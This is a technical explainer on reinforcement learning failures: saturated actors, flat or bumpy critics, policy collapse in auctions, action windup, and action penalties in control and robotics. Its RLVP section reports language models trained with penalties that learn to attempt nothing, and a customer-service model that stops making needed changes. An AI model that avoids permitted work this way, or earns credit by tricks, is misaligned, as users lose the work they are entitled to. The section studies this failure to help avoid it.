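The same thing can happen in larger tasks. If a task is deterministic and gives a reward only at the end, an action's true value is γᴺ times that reward, where N is the number of further steps the policy needs to reach the end. Because N is a whole number, the value changes in jumps and is flat between them. TD3, a widely used successor to DDPG, has the same two update rules and the same weakness.

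Yet only about 1% of runs fail, even though the actor drifts right in half of them. Most runs succeed because a neural network cannot represent a sudden jump exactly. It usually turns the jump into a slope, which an actor can follow to the reward if it is close enough. The actor may also escape before the critic flattens. In a failed run that Matheron and colleagues examined, the network had instead produced a dip between 0.1 and the rewarded actions, so following the slope kept the actor where it was.

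One experiment replaced the actor's usual update with a search, to check whether that update was keeping the policy at the extreme. The search sampled 100 actions and picked the one with the highest estimated value, and the actor was trained to output it. The success rate quickly reached 100%, as it did with SAC, which also considers actions other than the current one.

Matheron and colleagues then tried two robot-control tasks with sparse rewards, and the search again beat DDPG. In one, a simulated runner, they also let a good pre-trained policy act in one of every 20 attempts. DDPG did considerably better with this help but still did not solve the task. These results suggest that the deadlock matters outside the toy task, although they warn that other kinds of failure may contribute in larger tasks.

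SAC escapes from flat regions because its entropy bonus widens the action distribution there until some samples reach a slope. But *AFU* (2024) describes a one-step task in which SAC gets stuck even with an accurate critic. Actions range from −1 to 1, and the best is 0.1, with a reward of 5. The reward falls by 100 times the squared distance from 0.1, so it is −76 at 1 and −44 at −0.6, but any action below −0.6 gets exactly 0. Early in training, SAC samples actions widely, and moving the distribution left makes the very negative rewards on the right less likely. Later the distribution narrows on the far left, and the drop in reward from 0 to −44 at −0.6 keeps it there. An accurate value for 0.1 does not help, because SAC's update follows the slope at the actions it samples.

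A trained critic can be bumpy as well as flat. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, trained DDPG's critic on a task that gives a reward of 1 for actions close to 0.5 and 0 for all others. The critic's estimates varied irregularly across the whole range of actions, so the slope at a given action could point in either direction. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, observed actors stuck on small peaks of the critic in harder tasks, such as controlling a robotic hand. They found the best action more often when they used simplified copies of the critic and trained several actors, taking the action with the highest estimate.

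### When the winning bids disappear

A policy can also get stuck because it stops sampling informative actions. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studies this in simulated auctions, with five auctions per episode. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid, and the opponent always bids 5. Each win is worth 10 to the agent, but it receives that value only at the end of the episode. Bidding just above 5 every time earns the most, almost 25. Bidding 10 earns nothing because the cost cancels the gain, and bidding below 5 earns nothing because the agent always loses.

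The policy draws bids from a normal distribution that starts with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At first it wins every auction without making a profit. Lower winning bids earn more, so training moves the mean down towards 5. The best bids are just above 5, and bids below 5 lose. Suppose one update overshoots and puts the mean at 4. With the same standard deviation, about 2.3% of bids still win, or roughly six of the 250 bids in each round of training. If the mean reaches 3, a winning bid occurs about once in 126 rounds.

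REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, weights each action by the reward that followed it and needs no critic. When every episode in a batch earns zero reward, the update is zero. Adding a learned baseline can produce nonzero updates, but they don't consistently move the policy back toward the winning bids.

Kumar and colleagues ran three random seeds for each setting. With a fixed step size, none of the 18 REINFORCE runs kept a high reward for 500 rounds. Ten improved and then collapsed, two stayed at a low reward, and six never earned a meaningful reward. They also tested an actor-critic method, which uses a critic's estimate of the next state's value instead of waiting for the final reward. With the middle of three step sizes, all three runs improved considerably before their reward fell to almost zero and stayed there.

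Two changes helped REINFORCE most. The first was dividing the step size by the length of the gradient, which limits how far a single update can move the weights. The second was replacing ReLU with softplus as the function that keeps the network's outputs from going negative. ReLU outputs zero for any negative pre-activation and has a derivative of exactly zero there, which is another form of saturation. Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ) for a pre-activation z, is a smooth version of ReLU whose derivative never reaches zero.

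The table pools the three step-size settings for each treatment. "Sustained" means an average reward of at least 5 over the last 100 rounds, which is a low threshold when the maximum is 25.

| Treatment | Rounds | REINFORCE, sustained | Actor-critic, sustained | Actor-critic, collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step size, ReLU output | 500 | 0 of 18 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Fixed step size, softplus output | 500 | 15 of 18 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
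| Limited step, ReLU output | 1,000 | 18 of 18 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Limited step, softplus output | 1,000 | 17 of 18 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The rows are not a fair comparison of the treatments, because step size and training length differ. The actor-critic runs with softplus and a fixed step size avoided collapse partly because they learned slowly. In a separate comparison with larger steps and 1,000 rounds, all six runs collapsed.

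Kumar and colleagues also found that 23 of 27 runs earned zero throughout when the first bids were not centred on 10. Centring let the agent reach winning bids but did not prevent a later collapse. A learned baseline made REINFORCE steadier with a softplus output and a moderate step size, but runs with a ReLU output and a fixed step size still failed.

Dividing the gradient by its length limits the step by shrinking large gradients, but it also enlarges small ones, much as Adam does. This rescaling helps beside a cliff, but it could speed up drift while the reward is still uninformative, which the study did not test.

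To see why the actor-critic method kept failing, Kumar and colleagues examined one run shortly before it collapsed. In a state with two auctions left, they estimated the true value of each bid by simulating the rest of the episode 50,000 times. A losing bid was worth about 10, because the agent had already won one auction, and a winning bid just above 5 was worth about 15. The critic's estimates implied about 0 for the losing bid and −5 for the winning one. They left out almost all of the payment due at the end of the episode, so they counted a win only as a cost. This pushed the actor toward lower bids, and smaller steps would only have slowed its move in the wrong direction.

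This critic failed differently from the critic in 1D-TOY, which was flat but correct. The diagnosis covers a single state in a single run, so it shows one way the collapse can happen but not how often it does. The study is also small, with one fixed opponent and only four units per network layer. Its reward was informative from the start, so the study is better evidence of how a policy stays stuck than of how an uninformative reward makes it get stuck.

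### Clipping and windup

Many systems, instead of using a squashing function, let the policy draw any number and then clip it to the allowed range. If the limit is 1, draws of 1.2 and 7 both become 1. Ciosek and Whiteson (2018) explain in *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* how this removes the learning signal. Two draws beyond the limit lead to the same executed action and the same expected reward, so comparing them doesn't show which way to move the policy's centre. Only a draw inside the range is useful. With a limit of 1 and a width of 0.5, a policy centred on 2 draws inside the range about once in 44 attempts, and a policy centred on 3.5 does so about once in 3.5 million.

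The centre can get that far out even when the reward is informative. Suppose full force is the best action for a while. Draws beyond 1 execute as full force and do better than draws inside the range, so each update moves the centre outwards, even past 1. Once nearly all draws exceed the limit, the reward stops pushing the centre in either direction. Sampling noise can still move it, but is as likely to move it outwards as back. If a gentler action later becomes better, the data will contain almost no evidence of it.

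*Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (Williams, Schlossman et al., 2021) calls this action windup, after a problem in control engineering. Some controllers add up past errors, so that a heater works harder the longer a room stays cold. If the heater is already at full power, the sum keeps growing without any effect. When the room becomes too warm, the heater stays on until the sum has run back down. In action windup, the centre of the policy likewise drifts beyond the action limit and has to move back before the actions leave the extreme. A tanh does not solve the problem, because its input can still grow without limit.

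Windup can happen without a critic, because sampled rewards are enough to push the policy's centre past the limit. A critic can help the policy recover. Ciosek and Whiteson set the policy's width from the critic's curvature, so exploration increases when the policy moves from a peak into a flat region.

Williams and colleagues instead add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. For limits of −1 and 1, it is

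$$L_\mu = c\sum_j \max\big(|\mu_j|-0.9,\;0\big)^2,$$

averaged over the sampled states, where μⱼ is the policy's centre for the j-th component of the action. The penalty is zero while every centre stays within 0.9 of the middle. The weight c adjusts itself during training. It doubles when the average of the squared excess, summed over the components, rises above 0.015 and halves when that average falls below about 0.007.

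The penalty works where the other signals fail because its gradient depends only on the centre. It does not need a sampled action to fall inside the limits, a slope in the critic or a responsive squashing function. With c = 1 and a centre of 3.5, the gradient is 2 × (3.5 − 0.9) = 5.2, which pushes the centre back towards the range.

Williams and colleagues tested the penalty on a simulated space shuttle that had to glide as far north as possible during re-entry. They trained policies with PPO and flew them from 1,000 random starting points. The average return was 34.67 with the penalty and 28.65 without it. Every flight with the penalty met the required end conditions, while seven without it did not. These flights show how reliable a trained policy is, but not how much the result would vary if training were repeated. More direct evidence of windup is that, without the penalty, the centre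 drifted past the limit in several parts of the flight and never came back.

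## How does a penalty on large actions bring the policy back?

The penalty that Williams and colleagues added to their shuttle policy grows stronger the further the policy's centre moves out. The errors that push an action outwards usually do not. Suppose the critic has a spurious slope s, meaning that its estimate rises by s for each extra unit of action although the true reward is flat. The actor then maximises s·a, which has no maximum, so the action grows without limit. Subtracting (λ/2)a², where λ is the strength of the penalty, changes the objective and its slope to

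$$J(a) = s\,a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,a^2, \qquad \frac{dJ}{da} = s - \lambda a.$$

The action settles at a = s/λ, where the slope is zero. With s = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, it settles at 0.1. Each update with step size α closes a fraction αλ of the remaining distance to this point, so if the critic improves and s shrinks, the action moves back towards zero. Adam changes how fast the action moves but not where it settles, since the gradient is zero at the same point.

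A penalty on the policy's centre also limits the random walk caused by sampling noise. In the earlier example, with α = 0.01 and random steps of 0.1, the centre wandered further and further from its start. With λ = 0.1, the pull towards zero balances the noise and keeps the centre's typical distance from zero at 0.1/√(2αλ), or about 2.2, however long training continues.

### Cheap control

Control engineers have long relied on the same effect in the linear-quadratic regulator. *Generalized State-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Underactuated Systems through Bayesian Optimization* (2021) gives the regulator's best action as −Kx, where x is the deviation from the target and the gain K determines how strongly the controller responds. The formula for K contains the inverse of R, the weight on the squared control action.

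The simplest case is a system in which the action directly sets the rate at which x changes, with the cost

$$\int_0^\infty \big(x^2 + R\,a^2\big)\,dt, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad K = \frac{1}{\sqrt{R}}.$$

With R = 1 the gain is 1, with R = 0.01 it is 10, and with R = 0.0001 it is 100. As R goes to zero, the gain goes to infinity. If the system starts one unit from its target, the controller applies the same total push whatever R is, but in a shorter burst as R shrinks. *Singular Infinite Horizon Quadratic Control of Linear Systems with Known Disturbances* (2016) finds the same behaviour in a more general problem, where the control approaches an impulse at the starting moment as the penalty on it goes to zero.

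Engineers call this limit cheap control and use it mainly as a theoretical benchmark. For example, *Entanglement-assisted quantum feedback control* (2015) uses it to find the lowest cost that any controller of a quantum system could reach.

As the penalty shrinks, the regulator's gain grows more slowly than the runaway action. Cutting the penalty to a hundredth multiplies the gain by 10 but multiplies s/λ by 100. Each further increase in gain helps the regulator less, because the deviation is already disappearing quickly, whereas a spurious slope adds the same predicted reward for every extra unit of action.

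Lowering the penalty on control does not always make a problem easier, either. In *On the Computational Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control*, Westenbroek, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2022) studied how far ahead a controller has to plan to keep a system stable. In some systems, a smaller penalty shortens this planning horizon. In others, forcing the measured quantity straight to its target makes another part of the system unstable, and the horizon grows without limit as the penalty goes to zero. Their reinforcement learning simulations found a similar difference between systems.

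Another reason to penalize large actions is that models are often accurate only for small ones. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) favours low gains because its linear model of a fluid flow holds only for small inputs. But with the gain very low, the controller hardly reduced the oscillation. Similarly, a critic is most reliable near the actions in its training data, and a penalty can help keep the actor close to those actions.

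### The seller with a penalty

In the earlier seller example, revenue per customer rises by 0.5 for each unit of price until the buyers learn. The penalty acts on this slope as it does on a critic's error. With λ = 0.1, the price settles at 0.5/0.1 = 5 instead of continuing to rise.

Now suppose the buyers learn what the product is worth, and the chance of a sale at price p becomes 1 − p/10, or zero above 10. The seller's objective becomes

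$$p\Big(1-\frac{p}{10}\Big) - 0.05\,p^2,$$

which is highest at p = 3.33. With a step size of 0.1, the price comes within 0.05 of that value after about 115 updates. The seller then earns 2.22 per customer. The best possible revenue is 2.5, at a price of 5, so the penalty costs the seller 11%.

A weaker penalty distorts the final price less but offers less protection before the buyers learn. With λ = 0.02, the price rises from 1 towards 0.5/0.02 = 25. It passes 10 after about 235 updates, compared with 180 without a penalty. If the buyers learn only once the price has settled at 25, nobody buys, and small price changes don't affect revenue, so without a penalty the price would stay there. The penalty has a slope of −0.02 × 25 = −0.5 at that price, so it lowers the price by 0.05 in the first update and brings it below 10 after about 460 updates. Sales then resume, and the price settles at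 4.55, where the seller earns 2.48, less than 1% below the best possible revenue. Any λ above 0.05 would have kept the price below 10 throughout.

The penalty supplies a gradient where the reward has none, but it always pushes the action toward zero, so it helps only if the reward becomes informative somewhere on the way. In the auctions that Kumar and colleagues studied, a policy got stuck bidding below 5 and losing, and a penalty on the bid would have pushed it further from the winning bids. A designer can instead penalise the distance from a sensible default a₀, with (λ/2)(a − a₀)². Robot tasks often have such a default built in. *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator* (Raffin, 2025) describes a four-legged robot whose actions are offsets from a default joint position, usually a stable stance, so zero is a reasonable action to return to. In other tasks, the same penalty may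 leave the agent doing nothing.

### Where to put the penalty

Adding the penalty to the reward is the most general option, because every reinforcement learning algorithm uses a reward. The critic then learns the penalty as part of its value estimate, including penalties on later actions that the current one makes necessary. But if the actor follows the critic's gradient, the penalty affects it only after the critic has learned it, and the squashing function shrinks the penalty's gradient before it reaches the actor. In a system that clips actions, the penalty must also depend on the action the policy sampled before clipping, because a penalty on the executed action is the same for every sample beyond the limit.

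A penalty on the drawn number also limits the width of the policy. For a bell curve with centre μ and width σ, the average penalty is (λ/2)(μ² + σ²). An entropy bonus of weight β, which would otherwise widen the curve without limit, then balances the penalty at

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\beta/\lambda}.$$

With β = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the width settles at about 0.32.

A penalty on the centre alone does not limit the width in this way. He and colleagues trained one policy for their simulated dog with a penalty on the centre of the pre-activation, and another with an entropy bonus measured after squashing. The centres ended up almost the same distance from the limits, but the typical widths differed by a factor of about 1.8 and the scores by 129 points. A penalty can also be too weak to counter a strong entropy objective. When *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based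 Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaced SAC's squashing function with an action penalty from another algorithm, MPO, performance fell drastically. The paper suggests that SAC's entropy objective may have widened the action distribution too much.

Designers can also put the penalty directly in the actor's loss, the quantity that its training minimises. The reward then stays unchanged, and the actor feels the penalty immediately, without waiting for the critic. It makes a large difference whether this penalty applies to the squashed action or to the pre-activation u. The two penalties pull u towards zero with strengths

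$$\lambda\,\tanh(u)\,\big(1-\tanh^2 u\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\,u.$$

The table compares them for λ = 1.

| Pre-activation | Pull from a penalty on the squashed action | Pull from a penalty on the pre-activation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.0098 | 3 | 306 |
| 5 | 0.00018 | 5 | 27,500 |
| 10 | 0.000000008 | 10 | 1.2 billion |

With a step size of 0.01 and no other gradient, penalizing an actor's pre-activation brings it from 5 to 1 in 160 updates, while penalizing the squashed action takes about 276,000 updates to do the same.

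The penalty on the squashed action is better at preventing saturation than at reversing it, because its pull is strongest at a pre-activation of about 0.66 and weakens beyond that. In experiments by He and colleagues, both kinds of penalty kept the policy's centre well inside the limits when applied during training. The derivative of tanh shrinks the critic's slope s and the squashed-action penalty's pull by the same factor, so the action still settles at s/λ if s is smaller than λ. If s is larger, s/λ is outside the range of tanh, so the pre-activation grows without limit and the penalty fails to prevent saturation.

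A penalty on the pre-activation always stops its growth eventually, because as the pre-activation moves away from zero, the penalty's gradient grows and tanh passes back less of the critic's gradient. Even if the critic's slope is 100 times λ, the pre-activation settles at about 2.5, where the action is 0.987 and the derivative of tanh is about 0.025. That derivative is small, but it still lets the actor respond if the critic's slope changes direction.

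A soft bound, such as Williams and colleagues' penalty, penalizes actions only when they pass a threshold. It therefore does not distort a policy whose best actions are moderate, but it also does not correct drift within the bound. The threshold of 5 in *VRL3* keeps the pre-activation well below the point where the computed gradient is exactly zero, although an actor at 5 is already heavily saturated.

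A penalty that grows with the square of the excess over the threshold pulls harder the further out the policy goes, so it can counter any constant outward slope. If the penalty is instead proportional to the excess, its pull is constant, and a stronger outward slope will overcome it.

### Penalties in robotics training

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), an influential paper on training robots with sparse rewards, used a penalty of this kind. A simulated arm had to push a box, slide a puck or pick up an object. The reward was −1 at each step until the object was in the right place, so an agent that never succeeded always received the same reward. To prevent saturation, the paper added the square of the pre-activations to the actor's loss.

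The penalty gave the agent no information about how to do the task. DDPG, the underlying algorithm, solved none of the three tasks on its own. It succeeded when training also treated failed attempts as successes at reaching wherever the object had ended up, which made the reward informative.

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later tuned this algorithm's settings on a simulated robot hand that had to rotate a block. It tried 40 random combinations, with penalty coefficients from 0 to 1, and chose 1.0, the largest value in the range. The search varied many settings at once, so it is weak evidence of how much the penalty itself helped. *panda-gym* (2021), a set of tasks for another robot arm, copied these settings, including the coefficient of 1.0.

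*Hindsight Experience Replay* describes a penalty on the input of the tanh. *Creativity in Robot Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which uses a standard version of the same method, instead describes a quadratic penalty on the actions before the system rescales them to their maximum value. Taken literally, that is a penalty on the output of the tanh. The distinction could matter because the two penalties are very different for an actor that is already saturated.

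Robot training with PPO more often uses a soft bound, usually called a "bounds loss". *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) clips the actions of a simulated humanoid at 8 and adds a penalty proportional to the excess, with a coefficient of 0.0005. The penalty is meant to prevent "bang-bang" control, in which the policy jumps between extremes. Its small, constant gradient could not counter a strong reward gradient, but clipping makes the reward flat beyond the bound, so the penalty only has to outweigh noise there. In berternats's forum thread *PPO for rl_games vs skrl*, a configuration for the rl_games training library sets the bounds loss coefficient to 0.0001.

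*UniBYD* (2025), a system for training robot hands to manipulate objects, pairs a soft bound with an entropy bonus that fades during training. According to the paper, the policy's centre can easily drift out of range while the bonus encourages exploration. The walking policies that He and colleagues trained with a bonus also tended to drift out of range.

A wide soft bound makes sense for these robots because large actions can be useful. The action often sets a target position for a joint, and a simple controller applies more torque the further the joint is from its target. To recover from a hard push, a policy may set a target the joint cannot reach so that the joint moves quickly in the right direction. Raffin attributes this explanation to a colleague. In the four-legged robot Raffin examined, the allowed range was −100 to 100, but fewer than 0.1% of the trained PPO policy's actions were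 beyond ±5, so a bound at 8 would hardly have affected that policy.

The right strength for a penalty depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 100 also multiplies the critic's slopes by 100, so λ has to grow by the same factor to keep s/λ unchanged. Reward scale made a large difference when Ye, Zhang and Sun (2018) used DDPG to train a simulated car to follow the vehicle ahead, in *Automated Vehicle's behavior decision making using deep reinforcement learning and high-fidelity simulation*. The car learned in about 800 episodes with rewards between roughly −1 and 1, but learned almost nothing when the same rewards were multiplied by 100.

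Ye and colleagues blamed oversized updates, which could disable units in the critic and leave the actor's tanh stuck in saturation. They cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its previous value and added a penalty on the actor's weights, which indirectly limits the input to the tanh. The car then learned in about 700 episodes. Since they made both changes together, the result does not show whether the penalty was necessary.

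### A test on runs that never start learning

The most detailed test of the penalty comes from *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021). They studied why identical agents trained on the same task with different random seeds often end up with very different scores. They used DrQ-v2, a variant of DDPG that learns from camera images, and chose the five tasks with the most variable results from a standard set of simulated control problems: turning an object with a finger, walking, hopping, swinging up a two-link pendulum and reaching a target with an arm.

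They first trained the agent 40 times on each task. On the walking task, most runs did well, but several had made no progress after 500 episodes, and most of these had still made none after 1,000.

Bjorck and colleagues then ruled out several explanations for the variation in scores between runs. An unlucky start was not the cause, because pairs of runs with the same initial weights and early experience did not end up with similar scores. The tasks did not require great precision, because replacing some of a trained agent's actions with random ones lowered the score only gradually. Most of the variation also remained when the agent started with some ability to interpret images.

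Early in training, the average action size was close to the limit of 1 in all the walking runs examined, and the actor's gradients were very small. Most runs escaped and then improved steadily, but in the failed runs the actions stayed near the limit throughout. Poor exploration didn't explain the failures, because this agent adds its noise after the tanh squashing function. Bjorck and colleagues concluded that the saturated tanh was blocking the gradient.

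They added a penalty of λ times the squared pre-activation to the actor's loss. To choose λ, they briefly trained the hopping agent with values from 0.1 down to 0.000001. The largest values restricted the actions too much, and even the smallest helped, so they used it.

Such a tiny penalty can work because Adam enlarges its gradient to a normal step. When every state is saturated, the critic's gradient almost disappears, and the penalty supplies most of what remains. At a pre-activation of 5, the penalty's gradient is 0.00001, still a thousand times the constant Adam uses to prevent division by zero. Once the actor leaves saturation, the critic's gradient is usually far larger than the penalty's, so the penalty should have little effect on the final policy.

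The table shows the mean score and, in brackets, the standard deviation between runs. Bjorck and colleagues used 10 seeds for the penalty.

| Task | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 122.0 (76.0) | 128.0 (42.1) |
| Finger turning | 278.6 (221.2) | 431.6 (160.6) |
| Hopping | 176.2 (90.3) | 241.7 (46.5) |
| Reaching | 678.0 (167.3) | 584.6 (236.8) |
| Walking | 769.1 (350.1) | 956.3 (15.4) |
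| Average | 404.8 (181.0) | 468.4 (100.3) |

The walking task gives the clearest support for the diagnosis. With the penalty, the actions no longer saturated in any of the 10 runs, and the variation between runs almost disappeared. On the reaching task, the mean score fell by 93 points and the variation grew. With so few runs, that drop is only about one standard error and may be chance, but the penalty did not help on every task.

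Two other ways of stabilising training, limiting the size of the gradients and starting with a small learning rate, each lowered the average score. Normalising the features that feed into the last layer of both the actor and the critic raised it to 568.2, more than the penalty did.

Bjorck and colleagues combined the penalty with this normalisation and some extra early training of the image network. All five tasks improved, including reaching, with an average score of 594.0 and an average standard deviation of 81.8 over 40 seeds. The combined agent also tolerated much higher learning rates. At 30 times the usual rate, it scored 960.1 on the walking task, while the original agent scored 25.5. Across 21 tasks, the combination more than halved the average standard deviation, although two tasks, running with a simulated cheetah and walking on four legs, got worse. It is unclear how much of this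 came from the penalty, since normalisation alone had already achieved most of the gain on the original five tasks.

The walking agents received some reward from the start of training, even in the failed runs. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a penalty can reverse an actor's saturation, but it does not show that an uninformative reward caused the saturation. Bjorck and colleagues came closer to testing that cause on four sparse-reward tasks, where they suspected that training without any reward might damage the networks. They delayed the combined agent's weight updates until it received its first nonzero reward. The average score rose only from about 690 to 705, which they did not consider significant. But this agent already had the penalty and the normalisation, so there may have been little drift left to prevent.

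### When the penalty did not help

Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, tested penalties on a failure that looked similar. Most simulated robots return to their starting position at regular intervals during training. Without these resets, SAC often failed to learn or learned much more slowly. In one task, a robot arm received a reward of 100 for each target it reached and nothing otherwise. With no resets, it often stayed still or pressed against its joint limit for long periods. In another task, a four-legged robot in a narrow corridor came to rest against the walls.

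Farrahi and Mahmood concluded that large or saturated actions were probably not the main cause of their agent's poor exploration. Large actions had been a plausible cause because, when they fixed the centre and width of the arm's policy by hand, the arm collected the most reward with a centre near zero. With a centre far from zero and a small width, the arm could get stuck at its joint limit. They then tried one penalty in the reward and another in the actor's objective, with six strengths for each and 10 runs per experiment. Neither penalty restored the performance the agent had with resets, and the only gain was a slight improvement in the corridor.

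Their penalty in the actor's objective differed slightly from the one Bjorck and colleagues used. By their definition, it applies to the squashed action, so it has little effect on an actor that is already heavily saturated. SAC also measures entropy after squashing, which pulls the policy's centre inwards, so a further penalty may have had less to correct than in DDPG.

Still, the result fits their suspicion that the critic gave some states and actions much higher values than others, so the policy kept heading for the same places. Normalising the critic's hidden layers restored the lost performance in both simulated tasks, which supports this explanation. A penalty would not remove such a preference. It reduces the action to s/λ, which has the same sign as s, so a robot that the critic steers towards a wall keeps heading there with less force.

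## What does the penalty cost, and can it be removed later?

A penalty on large actions changes the objective, so even perfect training may not produce the best policy for the task. The seller in the earlier example lost some revenue this way. The penalty can also do harm early in training, because until the agent has received some reward for the task, it can improve its score only by taking smaller actions.

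### When full force is the right answer

Take a cart that starts at rest and must come to rest at a target as soon as possible, using a force between −1 and 1. The fastest plan is full force towards the target for half of the trip and full force in the other direction for the rest. Now add a charge for effort, so that the controller minimises

$$T + \frac{\lambda}{2}\int_0^T a^2\,dt,$$

where T is the trip time. If λ is below 2, the best controller still starts and ends at full force, but it changes direction gradually and spends a fraction λ/(1 + λ/2) of the trip below full force. If λ is above 2, the force never exceeds √(2/λ). The results are the same for any distance.

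| λ | Largest force | Share of trip below full force | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 8% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 100% | 73% |

A weak penalty on the action has almost no effect on performance here, because for most of the trip full force saves enough time to outweigh the penalty. A penalty on the pre-activation, by contrast, always keeps the action slightly inside the limit.

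Whether the extra time matters depends on what the designer wants. In the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, an older version of the valley task with a few fixed actions, the agent loses one point per step until it reaches the flag. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, note that the best policy there uses only full force left and full force right. In the continuous version, the aim is to reach the goal using as little energy as possible, so the motor penalty is part of the task and does not bias the result, though it makes the task much harder to learn.

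### The car that learns to stand still

Gymnasium subtracts a motor penalty of 0.1 × a² per step and gives 100 points for reaching the goal. A car that used full force for all 999 steps and arrived on the last one would still score 0.1, while a car that never moved would score 0. Standing still is therefore never the best policy if all rewards count equally. With a discount factor of 0.99, though, standing still is better than a full-force route that takes more than about 240 steps.

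An agent that has never reached the goal has seen only the penalty. If it draws its actions from a normal distribution, training moves the mean to zero and narrows the distribution, because both changes reduce the penalty. If the network sets the log of the standard deviation, ln σ, Adam with a step size of 0.001 can shrink σ by a factor of about 2.7 every 1,000 updates. The car soon stops moving far enough to find the goal by accident. Meanwhile, its score rises from about −33, the average for uniformly random forces over a full attempt, to 0, so the learning curve looks like progress.

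The documentation for OpenAI's *MountainCarContinuous v0* warns that an agent that does not reach the target soon enough will learn not to move and will no longer find it. In the *PC-PG* (2020) experiments, PPO quickly learned to do nothing and never recovered. With an added bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, it solved the task on only some of the five seeds. The paper's own method, which uses a collection of policies to direct exploration, succeeded on all five.

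Colas and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of DDPG per setting and measured how often it reached the goal at least once within 50,000 steps. It did so in 22% of trials with noise added to the actions and in 42% with noise added to the actor's weights. A search that ignored the reward and tried varied policies reached the goal in fewer than 4,000 steps on average, often with its initial, essentially random policies.

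They blame the penalty for pushing DDPG in the wrong direction before it finds the goal. That is plausible, but their comparison also changes how the agent explores. A randomly chosen policy responds consistently to the car's position and velocity throughout an attempt, which can build momentum better than fluctuating noise. DDPG's actions can also drift to a limit without a penalty, so the car may not be standing still in every failed run. Running DDPG without the penalty would separate these causes.

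Colas and colleagues also trained DDPG on *Half-Cheetah*, a simulated runner with a motor penalty of the same size. The runner earns reward for its speed at every step, and DDPG learned to run with or without exploration noise. So the penalty is much less dangerous when the task reward is informative from the start.

The trap can also be temporary. *Distributed Soft Actor-Critic with Multivariate Reward Representation and Knowledge Distillation* (Akimov, 2019) describes a competition entry that trained a simulated human with 22 muscles to walk. The reward penalized effort, and Akimov added a bonus for speed because earlier agents did not move. Even with this bonus, one agent spent about the first 30 hours of training learning to stand with minimal effort before it learned to walk. Another agent, whose critic had a separate output for each part of the reward, began learning to move immediately.

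### A penalty with no outcome reward

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested a penalty as the only training signal. Li and Shi trained a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to prove theorems in Lean, a system that checks each step of a proof. Each step that produced an error incurred a penalty, and neither progress nor a finished proof earned a reward. Success fell to essentially zero on all three seeds. The easiest way to avoid errors is to attempt nothing, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap.

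Without a penalty, three signals each kept success well above zero on every seed: credit for any valid step, credit for progress, and credit for progress only in proofs that eventually succeeded. When the penalty was combined with a credit, two seeds collapsed and the third reached perfect success. Li and Shi caution that the exact figures are noisy at this scale and emphasize only which signals avoided collapse.

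This experiment had no outcome reward, whereas the car in the valley has one that it has not yet found. The two situations can be equivalent under Li and Shi's training method, which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, they all receive the same outcome reward, so only the penalty distinguishes one attempt from another.

Li and Shi give four rules for avoiding the trap:

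- Penalise specific actions that a program can check, such as deleting files, and never a mere lack of progress.
- Keep a reward for the outcome, and let it drive the learning.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct alternative.
- Make sure that the model sometimes tries that alternative, if necessary by showing it a few examples, and that it cannot earn the credit by a trick.

The second rule does not help while every attempt fails, but the credit can. In a software-repair experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model solved essentially no tasks, so it learned nothing from the outcome reward. With that reward alone, it took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. With penalties and credits added, it took 6.5 on one seed and 11.4 on the other. Part of this increase is automatic, because the credits rewarded running tests and making edits. The model did not become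 inactive, though it still did not fix the bugs.

A penalty on large actions fits the first rule badly, because a strong push is not a mistake in itself and is necessary for success in the valley. Li and Shi saw a similar conflict in simulated airline customer service, where they penalised the model for breaking general rules such as confirming before making a risky change. The model stopped attempting such changes, and its performance collapsed within a few iterations. Using more specific rules that matched the needs of the task and fading the penalty out early removed the harm, but did not beat using the outcome reward alone.

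### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Some additions to the reward provably do not change the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered a shaping term of the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state, and γ and s′ are the discount factor and the next state, as before. They proved that adding F to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies the same, whatever potential the designer chooses.

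The idea of the proof is that the terms cancel along any path. The discounted total of the shaping terms is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. The total depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not control, so every policy's score changes by the same amount. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) point out that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal. For tasks without discounting, the proof also requires that the task eventually end under any policy and that the potential be zero at the end.

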